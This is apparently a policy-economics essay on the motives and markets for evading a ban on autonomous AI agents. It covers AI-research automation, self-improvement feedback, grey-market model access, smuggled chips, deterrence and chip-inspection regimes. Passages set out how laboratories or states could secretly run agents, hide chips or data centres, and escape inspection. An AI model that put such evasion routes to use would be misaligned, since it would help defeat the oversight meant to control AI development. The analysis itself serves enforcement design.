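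Patent races are an exception. If two firms are a month apart in developing the same product, and the patent will earn $500 million, an agent that saves the one behind five weeks could be worth the whole $500 million to its owner, though customers would get the product only a few days sooner. Most of that profit is a rent, as in races between high-frequency traders, and Jones and Summers mention this kind of business stealing as a reason firms may do too much research. Without a close rival and a discovery that a patent can protect, ordinary research gives a private evader only a weak motive to break the law.

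### Research that a service can do

The motive to evade a ban is weaker still if services that remain legal can do most of the research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is a very simple bounded service. It takes an amino acid sequence, predicts the protein's three-dimensional shape and stops. Biologists choose the protein, test the prediction where it matters and decide what to do with it. The developers also gave away predictions for some 200 million proteins, so much of the value went to other laboratories.

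Evolutionary program search automates more of the work. In AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, a language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions are then changed further. The system has improved on known solutions to problems in mathematics and computing. People choose the problem and set the scoring criteria, and the search can then run for thousands of rounds without them.

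*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen automatically scored experiments and benchmarks from AI research, including AlphaEvolve. In another, a team led by Wen had agents work in parallel on an AI alignment problem, how to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one, and reported that the agents did better than people who had worked on it for a limited time. In a third, agents beat a human record for training a small language model quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024 AI systems could reproduce the results of about 20% of the papers in a test called CORE-Bench, and that 15 months later they had nearly mastered the test.

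In each of these cases, somebody set a goal that a computer could score, and a bounded service could do the work. This supports Drexler's claim that services can automate research, at least where a computer can score the results.

### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Mathematics is the most favourable case for unsupervised work, because a computer can check a formal proof completely. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose ones that he considered important and difficult and that nobody had solved by August 2026. Each model got one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language for writing formal proofs.

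GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). The other four models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, Astra brought its total to five. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. Anyone who wanted to profit from such discoveries would have to pay for the failures too, since nobody knew beforehand which problems the models could solve.

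Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. OpenAI has disclosed little about how it obtains such results, so their cost is unknown. The company published the proofs for anyone to use. It may gain prestige and customers from them, but it does not own the mathematics.

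People still chose the problems, set the budgets and checked that the formal statements meant the same as the originals. Formal checking can be a large job. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem, about distances between points, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had formalised.

### Open-ended questions

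The AI systems did much worse on research that has no automatic test, which is most research. Kirgis and colleagues asked the researchers behind two unpublished papers on AI for the questions their papers set out to answer. One concerned the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data. They gave each question to Claude Opus 4.8, along with $3,000 of credit for running the model, access to graphics processors and the internet, and six days. The researchers who had supplied the questions then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

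They rejected both papers, which scored 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, though most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck. Their first ideas also resembled the authors' own. But they lacked judgement about which ideas to keep. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small experiments that couldn't have shown whether the ideas worked. When an AI reviewer repeatedly rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

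People wrote the questions, graded the papers, set the budgets, fixed a software fault, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer rewrites. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw much the same failures. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. The papers are still hard to defend, because one grader called the experiments "bizarre" and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

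Even these runs were bounded services, since people chose the question and set the time and budget. An autonomous researcher would also have to choose its own questions and decide when to drop one for another. The agents lacked the judgement for those decisions, and the engineering they did well is available legally. On this evidence, autonomy adds little to ordinary research so far. It could add a great deal if models learned to choose well, given how poorly human investors do it.

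### When the discovery improves the discoverer

AI research differs from other research in two ways. A developer that finds a better way to train models can use it in-house without publishing or selling it, so the developer may keep much more than 2.2% of the benefit. The improved model can then help with the next discovery.

An invented example shows how the gains compound. Two laboratories start level. One uses services the ban allows, and each year it cuts the computing needed to train a model of a given ability to a third. The other secretly uses an autonomous agent and cuts it to a quarter. After three years the first needs 1/27 of the original computing and the second needs 1/64, so training that costs the second $1 billion would cost the first about $2.4 billion. An ordinary invention would give the second laboratory a fixed advantage, but this advantage grows every year for as long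 as the methods stay secret.

The laboratory can also hide the source of its gains unusually well. It can use the agent only in-house and sell access only to the models the agent helped design, which is a legal service. A customer could not tell from the product how the laboratory made it.

Some of the gain would still go to others, because researchers change jobs, rivals work out each other's methods, and competition lowers prices. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that people who use AI chatbots gain substantially more from them than the companies earn in revenue. Much of the value of AI developers' work therefore also goes to other people, but a small share of a very large and growing sum may be enough to tempt developers to evade a ban.

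### Whether the feedback sustains itself

How large the sum becomes depends on the strength of the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask when progress in AI would keep accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computing stopped growing. In their model this happens if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

strength = return to research × research gain per point × points per unit of efficiency

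The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to reach a given ability) divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return is about 1. Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The score rises by about 6.5 points each time algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. For the strength to exceed 1, each point must therefore make AI research at least 15% (1/6.5) more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports about their own work that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. That gives a strength of about 0.59, which is too weak to sustain acceleration, though they believe it is rising.

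The conclusion is less secure than it looks, because researchers disagree about how fast algorithms improve. Applying the same formula to other estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite moves the threshold a long way:

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Gain per point needed for self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times (small models, initial training only) | 42% |
| 2.5 times (the largest models, initial training only) | 18% |
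| 3 times (the figure they use) | 15% |
| 3.5 times (all stages of training) | 13% |
| 10 times (a newer estimate for all stages) | 7% |

If the last figure is right, a gain of 9% per point is enough. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total research effort is now growing fivefold a year instead of threefold, the 15% in the middle row becomes 23%.

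A developer need not care much whether the strength of the feedback reaches one. The equations imply that, in the long run, feedback below that level multiplies the progress from adding people and computing by 1/(1 − strength), as long as the three quantities stay constant. A strength of 0.59 gives a multiplier of about 2.4. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), a separate theoretical model, also allows for rapid progress without self-amplification. In that model, self-amplification can also begin before progress visibly speeds up, so a regulator could not judge how strong the motive is from the speed of progress alone.

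Several things could stop the feedback early. If AI improves only some of the processes involved in training, the others soon become the bottleneck, as in Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues call this short-lived acceleration a growth spurt. AI may also become very good at optimising code, where success is easy to measure, without getting much better at work that customers pay for. The developer would then have cheaper training but little extra revenue.

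### What the companies report

Almost all the evidence about research inside the AI laboratories comes from the laboratories themselves. For its R&D Automation Index, Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the company's AI research and development Claude was "leading". The share was 26% in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and people supervised that work. In September OpenAI said it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities, and a month later OpenAI's agents still needed help with most research tasks of four to eight hours.

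Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues report that technical workers surveyed by METR thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview gave a figure of about four. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Cunningham and colleagues would like AI companies to publish what they spend on people, experiments and AI labour, and how many of their technical advances came from AI. Without these figures, outsiders can't calculate how much a laboratory would gain from an agent.

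The published figures also don't separate agents from services. An intern that works on assigned tasks is a service, and "leading" a project under supervision may be one too. Human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, but the company could drop that review without breaking a ban that permits services. The agent value gap in AI research is therefore the value of having a machine decide what to try next, continuously and without waiting for a person. The two rejected papers suggest that machines would make these decisions poorly at present. But many of the decisions can be scored automatically by training a model and measuring it, so machines could learn to make them sooner in AI research than in most other fields.

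### Who could use such an agent

Few organisations could act on this motive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. An evader with a copied model and a rented server could let an agent think of experiments but could not afford to run most of them. A large laboratory already has the chips and a legal reason to use them. It also has the revenue to buy more. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this second kind of feedback, in which better models raise income and the income buys more computing, already operates inside individual firms. A small illegal developer that had to avoid investors and customers would largely lack it.

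Military research gives states a similar motive for a different reason. A new weapon, sensor or code-breaking method is valuable mostly because rivals don't have it. A state that keeps the discovery secret keeps the whole benefit, since no competition passes it on to consumers. A lead of a few months might decide a conflict, or a government might merely believe that it would. Physical testing limits the gain, because engineers take longer to build and fly a missile than an agent takes to design one, but research on cyberattacks has no such delay. A government that feared falling behind might also judge an agent's value by the harm a rival's agent could do to its country, so even a doubtful advantage could seem worth having.

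## What evaders would pay for an illicit agent

A large laboratory or a state could build its own agent, but most firms that wanted to break the ban would have to buy one. The price would depend on the seller's costs and risks and on how much the buyer stood to gain.

### The price range

A buyer can always fall back on the best legal service. The most it would pay for an agent each year is therefore:

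ceiling = P + G − F

P is the price of the legal service, G is the buyer's private gain from evasion, and F is the buyer's expected penalty. At exactly this price, the buyer would do equally well with either system. The least a seller would accept is:

floor = C + R

C is the cost of producing the agent and supplying it to one customer. R is compensation for the seller's risk, which has to cover at least the penalty the seller expects from that sale. A market exists only where the ceiling is above the floor:

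G > (C − P) + F + R

Adding a dollar to either side's expected penalty narrows the range of prices both would accept by a dollar, because buyers then offer less or sellers ask for more. A seller with many customers can spread the risk of one prosecution among them, but each customer might also report the seller.

Take a firm that does 10,000 tasks a year and would gain $45 on each by using an unsupervised agent, as in the labour example. If it keeps the whole gap, the most it would pay on top of the legal price is $450,000 a year, before penalties. The other figures here are also invented, and they assume that the firm pays for computing separately:

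| | Per year |
|---|---|
| Price of the legal service | $100,000 |
| Firm's private gain from evasion | $450,000 |
| Firm's expected penalty | $150,000 |
| **Most the firm would pay** | **$400,000** |
| Seller's cost of supplying one customer | $40,000 |
| Seller's compensation for risk | $80,000 |
| **Least the seller would accept** | **$120,000** |

The illicit premium could be anything from $20,000 to $300,000. A seller with no competitors could charge close to the top of that range. Competing sellers would push the premium towards $20,000, which is less than 5% of what the firm gains.

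The market disappears if the gap is only $15 per task, the figure for a firm that may legally skip the checks. The gain is then $150,000, and the expected penalty cancels all of it. The firm would pay no more than $100,000, and no seller would supply an agent at that price.

The number of tasks also matters, because the gain grows with the amount of work while the penalty may not. A firm that gained $45 a task on 2,000 tasks a year would gain $90,000. If it faced the same expected penalty of $150,000, it would turn down an illicit agent offered at the legal service's price.

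### How evaders differ

The invented examples from trading and research give very different private gains:

| Evader | Private gain before penalties | What limits the price it would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Firm with 10,000 routine tasks | $450,000 a year | The cost of the supervision it avoids |
| Company doing ordinary research | $440,000 a year, if it keeps 2.2% of the benefit | Customers and imitators get the rest |
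| Trading fund | $85 million a year as the only evader, or $5 million if nine competitors also have agents | How many competitors the seller supplies |
| AI laboratory | About $1.4 billion on one training run after three years | It can build the agent itself |
| State | No clear value in money | It can build the agent itself, and its own law hardly binds it |

The trading fund would pay up to $85 million for exclusive use of the agent but might not be able to get it. If the seller supplied two funds, each would pay up to $45 million, for a total of $90 million. If it supplied all ten, each would pay only $5 million. The seller would do best to stop at two. But once those two had paid, it could earn more by selling to a third, and no court would enforce a promise not to. A fund that expected all its competitors to end up with the same agent would offer $5 million. The fund might do better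 to hire the developer and keep the agent in-house.

Laboratories and states have the most to gain from an illicit agent, but they have little reason to buy one, so the price of an agent might never reflect their gains. They would instead spend the money on engineers, chips and access to strong models, and their demand would raise those prices.

### Why a large gap need not mean a high price

Once somebody has built an agent, copying it costs almost nothing. Customers who receive the software can pass it on, and those who do compete with the original seller. Some of the software, such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that turns a language model into a personal agent, is already free. If an agent is mostly a legal model with a light layer on top, as Boaz Barak suggests, the seller can charge only for that layer.

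Buyers may also be able to assemble an agent themselves. Suppose the firm in the example could do this from legally available services, using $30,000 worth of an engineer's time each year. Its expected penalty would be about the same either way, so it would pay a seller no more than $130,000, even though its gain is still $450,000. If the cost of assembly fell below $20,000, the firm would break the ban without buying anything illegal. A regulator who found no trade in illicit agents therefore could not conclude that firms were complying.

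Fraud lowers the price in a different way. A buyer cannot sue over an illegal product, and it may be hard to tell a good agent from a bad one before paying. If only a share q of the agents on offer are genuine, and the rest do no more than the legal service, the ceiling becomes:

ceiling = P + q × G − F

If half of the agents were genuine, the firm would offer at most $175,000. If only a third were genuine, it would offer $100,000, which is less than an honest seller needs, so only frauds would still sell. Poor reliability has the same effect as fraud, since an agent that works half the time is worth about half as much at best. Trading funds would have particular reason to doubt sellers, because anyone with an agent that really beat the market could make more by using it than by selling copies.

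Sellers of scarce inputs are in a stronger position. An agent needs chips and a capable model. If the software is nearly free but evaders have to compete for a small supply of either chips or models, whoever controls that supply can take most of the evaders' gain. This happens only if the authorities can keep evaders away from the ordinary supply. A firm that can run its agent on the same rented servers as its legal software pays the ordinary price for computing.

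### What legal buyers pay now

AI companies that operate legally usually charge a fixed monthly subscription or charge for the amount of work the model does. Some sellers of customer service systems instead charge for each case the system resolves, so the seller bears the cost of failures. Charging this way would suit the buyer of an illicit agent well, but neither side could go to court if they disagreed about which cases had been resolved.

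Anthropic earns most of its revenue from usage pricing. This brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026. More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. Many firms therefore already pay more for legal AI than the example firm would gain from an illegal agent. At $2,400 a day, the median OpenAI researcher's spending on coding agents would come to $600,000 over 250 working days.

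Anthropic's total revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, then reached $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than the quarter before. Four quarters at that level would bring in about $67 billion.

These sums don't measure the agent value gap. Most customers probably use Claude as a tool or a bounded service, and a ban on agents wouldn't affect their spending. The insurer and the shop owner in the earlier example might each pay $100,000 for a legal service, although the shop owner would gain far more from an agent. If the service improved, both might spend more on it while the gap narrowed.

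Investors also help keep legal prices down by covering AI companies' losses. Financial Express reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion in 2025, so it spent about $2.75 for every dollar of revenue. The loss shrank to $693 million in the first half of 2026. An illicit seller would struggle to find investors willing to cover its losses, so its costs would be higher relative to the legal price, making an illicit market less viable.

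### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

No ban on agents is in force, so the nearest evidence about evasion comes from other restrictions on AI. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns on 1 April 2023 and lifted the block late that month. Although the block covered a chatbot that people used as a tool, it resembled a ban on agents in one respect. Italians still had legal substitutes, including the programming assistant GitHub Copilot and the chatbots Claude and Bard, so developers lost only the value ChatGPT had beyond those.

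Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, tried to measure that loss. They followed more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria, France and Spain. They measured how activity changed between the four working days before the ban and the four after it, and compared the change in Italy with the change in the other countries. Overall, the ban had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italians' output. However, it reduced the share of users who closed an issue (a logged fault or request) on a given day by 0.45 percentage points, compared with an average of about 1.4%.

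Less experienced programmers became slightly more productive without ChatGPT, perhaps because they had been losing time to its wrong answers. Their chance of doing any productive work on GitHub on a given day rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 23%.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the version that this paper replaced, had reported a more dramatic result a year earlier. It studied about 8,200 users and found that developers who listed an employer or other organisation were half as likely to release finished software on the first two working days of the ban. Their releases then returned to normal. Even in that version, broader measures of output showed no significant change.

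A few days may be too short to judge. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same ban using data on 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal, covering the eight weeks before the ban, the four weeks it lasted and the four weeks after. It found that losing ChatGPT lowered productivity by 6.4%, measured by new projects, saved code changes and proposals to merge code, and reduced developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%. At $60 an hour and 40 hours a week, 6.4% of a developer's time is worth about $154 a week. This conversion is generous because public activity on GitHub is only a rough guide to paid work.

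Italians looked for ways around the ban almost at once. Kreitmeir and Raschky estimate that on the first working day, the ban raised Google's index of search interest in tools for bypassing internet blocks by 52 points on a scale of 100. Use of one such tool was about 9% higher over the week. This activity could have hidden some of the ban's effect on output.

Either estimate of the loss would explain this behaviour, because even a small private gain is reason enough to evade a ban when there is almost no penalty and no extra cost. ChatGPT had a free version, and the authority was investigating OpenAI, not its users. The evasion also created little premium for illicit access. The same is probably true of the "secret cyborgs" who hide their use of AI from employers, since they can buy it at the ordinary price.

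### Resold access to restricted models

Restrictions on the strongest models are better evidence of what buyers would pay, because no free version is legally available to them. Anthropic doesn't sell to companies in China. In September 2025 it extended the rule to companies anywhere that are more than half owned by firms in countries it doesn't serve, according to CNA's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities*. An executive expected the lost revenue to be in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

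ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* reports that resellers offer Chinese developers access to Claude for as little as 10% of the official price. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* attributes the low prices to stolen credentials, the substitution of other models and the resale of customers' data. Sellers who have not paid for the access can charge very little, and customers whose data is collected give up that data in addition to the price they pay. Chinese developers can also use domestic models legally, which limits what they would pay for Claude.

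Some of the discount reflects an inferior product. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell programmers access to well-known models. The addresses of these services appeared in the code behind 187 research papers. For three of the services, the researchers tested 24 connections in all, each supposedly to a particular model. They compared the answers to a set of questions with those of known models, a method that was right 96% of the time on connections they had set up themselves.

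Eleven of the 24 connections appeared to lead to a different model. Another three matched the right model but gave unusually different answers. A few substitutes seemed to be newer or larger than the model the customer had ordered, but others were much cheaper. On a test of medical knowledge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the three unofficial ones.

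Buyers would not always notice the switch in ordinary use. One service appeared to supply a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in place of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Tested separately, the two models scored 43% and 45% on a set of difficult science questions, but 3% and 14% on competition mathematics. A customer who didn't need the mathematics might never notice the difference. Buyers of illicit agents would have the same problem, and it would probably be worse because an agent's decisions are harder to grade than test answers.

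Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote. A firm that depended on an illicit agent could lose it suddenly too. Few firms would pay such a seller much in advance or give it their customers' records.

The volume of forbidden use is large. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned that share of its revenue from customers it believed were violating its usage policies or commercial terms. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 at $33 billion, so at that share those customers would have spent between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. The figure covers every kind of violation, probably including rival laboratories training their own models on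 Claude's answers, so it doesn't show how much people would pay for autonomy.

### Smuggled chips

Unlike software, chips can't be copied. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, and Chinese buyers pay far more than American buyers for the chips that get through. The restriction applies whether the buyer runs tools, services or agents, so the prices reflect demand for AI in general.

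The best-documented prices are for a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. The first two prices in the table come from The Next Web (2026), which cites Reuters. Thubron, in *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, takes the third from the Financial Times. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) relays the last from three Chinese resellers who spoke to the South China Morning Post.

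| Date | Price in China | American price in the same report | Chinese price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan | About $550,000 | About 1 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | About $550,000 | 1.8 |
| June 2026 | Over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | 2.8 |
| November 2026 | 22 million yuan ($3 million) | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 4 |

The multiples depend heavily on the American price used. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* cites Washington Post reporting of quotes between $3 million and $3.4 million, but puts the American price at $500,000 to $600,000, which gives a multiple of five to six. The rise within China is clearer, since the price in yuan went up more than fivefold in about a year. The mark-up was smaller for an older generation, with eight-chip B200 servers selling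 in China for about 50% more than the standard price in July 2025, according to DIGITIMES.

Demand alone cannot explain the latest increase. On 16 November the American government stopped Chinese firms from renting advanced Nvidia hardware in data centres abroad. Rents for B300s in China then rose by nearly 10%, while Freedom Bunker reports a surplus of the same chips elsewhere and a 7% fall in American rents since October. If the chips had just become more useful, rents should have risen in both places. A high illicit premium can therefore reflect supply restricted by enforcement as well as the value of the product.

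Buyers who could not get the best chips bid up the price of older ones. Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* reports that servers using the five-year-old A100 chip roughly tripled in price within months, to as much as $82,000.

High prices have not stopped the trade in banned chips. Tom's Hardware, citing the Financial Times, put shipments to China at $1 billion or more in about three months of 2025. Its later report, *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, cites an Epoch AI estimate that smuggled chips supply around a third of China's AI computing, and possibly most of it. Traceable sales leave out nearly all of this market. C4ADS, an American non-profit, found $13.4 million worth of banned chips in one set of trade records from 2022 to 2025, but it counted only chips that the documents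 named.

The buyers' legal position helps explain both the prices and the volume. The American rules penalize sellers, whereas Chinese law in 2025 allowed people to trade the chips if they paid the proper taxes. Beijing has discouraged firms from buying the chips, but a Chinese buyer's expected penalty was low. A national ban on agents would presumably punish users too, so they would offer less.

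Mark-ups this large would matter a great deal to an ordinary firm. In the labour example, the agent uses $15 of computing per task and the legal service uses $10. If the evader had to pay 2.5 times the legal price for computing, the gap would fall from $45 to $22.50, and the firm would pay at most $225,000 a year on top of the legal price. At four times the legal price, the gap would be zero.

A trading fund could absorb the same increase. Even if all of the $5 million it spends on running an agent went on computing, paying four times as much would only reduce its gain from $85 million to $70 million if it were the sole evader. Higher computing prices would therefore deter firms doing routine work long before they deterred a fund with an agent that worked. They would deter neither if the firms and the fund could run their agents on chips they had bought or rented legally for something else.

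## How much enforcement the incentive would require

A regulator can deter evaders by catching more of them or by punishing those it catches more severely. The standard account of this choice is by the economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an essay from 1968. Becker treated an offender as someone who compares the gain from an offence with the expected penalty. The deterrence condition follows from this:

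chance of punishment × penalty ≥ private gain

For the firm that would gain $450,000 a year from an illicit agent, it gives these penalties:

| Yearly chance of punishment | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | $0.9 million |
| 22.5% | $2 million |
| 5% | $9 million |
| 1% | $45 million |

These figures hold only if courts punish every firm the inspectors catch. If half of those firms escape a penalty, a 5% chance of punishment requires a 10% chance of detection.

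The bottom row looks like the cheapest way to deter the firm, because inspections cost money and a larger fine costs the authorities almost nothing to impose, but large fines have two drawbacks. First, inspectors could mistake a long chain of legal services for an agent and punish a law-abiding firm. If the risk of this were 1% a year, a $9 million fine would cost the firm $90,000 a year on average, which might be enough to make it give up legal services too. Second, huge fines for minor offences leave little room to punish serious offences more heavily. A firm that already risked a $45 million fine by letting an agent send its invoices would have little more to lose by letting the agent do something dangerous.

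### Evaders who respond differently to fines

Under the condition, a 5% chance of losing $9 million counts the same as a certain loss of $450,000. Most people would find the gamble worse. Suppose the firm's owner has $10 million and cares equally about every 1% change in wealth. A 5% chance of a fine of about $6.1 million would then be enough to deter the owner. According to *law, public enforcement of* (2008), an entry in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, a regulator that relies on this effect to make fewer inspections and set higher fines collects less fine revenue overall. The extra risk also burdens people who dislike risk, and that burden can outweigh the savings on enforcement. A large company with many shareholders is probably closer to Becker's calculating offender, because each shareholder has only a little at stake.

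A firm also can't lose more than it has. If the firm in the example could lose only $2 million, a $9 million fine would deter it no more than a $2 million fine, so deterring it would require raising the chance of punishment from 5% to 22.5%. At 5%, the firm would expect to lose $100,000 and still come out $350,000 ahead. *The judgment proof problem* (1986) applies the same reasoning to accidents. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage has little reason to buy full insurance, since 70% of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A law can reduce the problem by also making parent companies and directors liable.

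Prison can deter people whose firms can't pay a fine or would pay it for them. The threat of prison also only has to outweigh the manager's gain, which may be much smaller than the firm's. A manager who expected a $50,000 bonus from the agent and faced a 5% chance of prison would be deterred if the sentence seemed as bad as losing $1 million. But prisons are expensive and people differ widely in how much they fear them, so economists usually recommend using fines as far as possible first. According to the dictionary entry, no simple formula gives the right prison sentence.

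Confiscating the profits does little by itself to deter evasion. A firm that loses its $450,000 only when caught still keeps it 95% of the time. Deterring it would take an additional fine of $8.55 million, only $450,000 less than without confiscation. Confiscation has more effect on a firm that has been evading for years, provided investigators can recover all its past gains. After ten years the firm would have $4.5 million in past gains to lose, and a fine of $4.05 million would be enough to make it stop.

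Other countries can't fine a state, but they can impose sanctions, though the gain from evading a ban may be too large for sanctions to match. Sytsma's median estimate of the value of an earlier takeoff was 60% of a year's GDP for each year gained. With a 50% chance of punishment, sanctions would have to cost the state 120% of a year's GDP to offset one year's gain. His figure is probably too high, but even a third of it would require sanctions costing 40%. Other countries would do better to prevent the gain by controlling the supply of chips or stopping the project before it pays off. They can also reward compliance, for example by selling chips only to countries that join the agreement.

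### Small users and large operators

The invented examples in earlier sections show how the problem changes with the size of the evader:

| Evader | Private gain | Penalty needed at a 5% chance | Penalty needed at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm with 10,000 routine tasks | $450,000 a year | $9 million | $0.9 million |
| Trading fund, as the only evader | $85 million a year | $1.7 billion | $170 million |
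| AI laboratory | $1.4 billion on one training run | $28 billion | $2.8 billion |

The laboratory has the most to gain, but it may be easier to deter than the fund because it needs large data centres that inspectors can find and has enough revenue to pay a penalty in the billions. A fund with a successful agent could make a lot of money with fairly little hardware. Firms doing routine work each have little to gain, but there are many of them.

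Suppose 200,000 firms could each gain $450,000 a year from an agent and could each lose at most $2 million if caught. For the expected penalty to match the gain, inspectors would have to examine 22.5% of the firms every year, or 45,000, even if an inspection always found the agent. At $20,000 per inspection, this would cost $900 million a year. If inspections found only half of the agents, the cost would double. Tips from employees and customers could reduce the cost by helping inspectors choose which firms to examine. Focusing on sellers could also reduce it, since there would be fewer of them than buyers, but this would miss any firm that built its own agent.

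### Proposals for finding and inspecting chips

Existing proposals for enforcing international agreements on AI deal mainly with large operators. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing it. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly below the level of leading models in August 2025, and require inspectors' approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

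To enforce these limits, governments would keep a register of chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site open to inspection. Members would submit their registers within 120 days, update them every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access, supported by cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Scher and colleagues expect the time needed to register a site to depend on its size:

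| Computing power of the site, in H100s | Target for registering it |
|---|---|
| More than 10,000 | Day 1 |
| More than 1,000 | Day 10 |
| More than 100 | Day 100 |
| 16 to 100 | Year 2 |
| A single chip | Never |

These are untested planning targets. New chips should be easier to track than existing ones because so few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print them. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals for chip makers and sellers to report transfers, and for an international registry of identifiers built into the chips. It adds that such measures need more technical research and might require owners to modify or retire existing hardware.

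Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. They think physical inspections could begin immediately, while most of the other methods they consider need years of research. One of the more promising methods is to attach a secure processor to each AI chip, where it could check what the chip was doing. They estimate that one version could be designed and tested in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

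### How much the inspectors would find

The best overview of these methods is *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight proposals. Nearly all include on-site inspectors, but only two include efforts to detect illegal trade in chips. The paper concludes that the proposals focus more on sites the authorities already know about than on finding the rest.

Public information gives a rough idea of how much inspectors could find. Epoch AI has identified the data centres that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It was looking only for large sites, so a government search should do better. Epoch AI has also traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

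Satellites are mainly useful for finding the largest sites. In one test, an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a precise limit, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. But Koopmanschap and Barten also say that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

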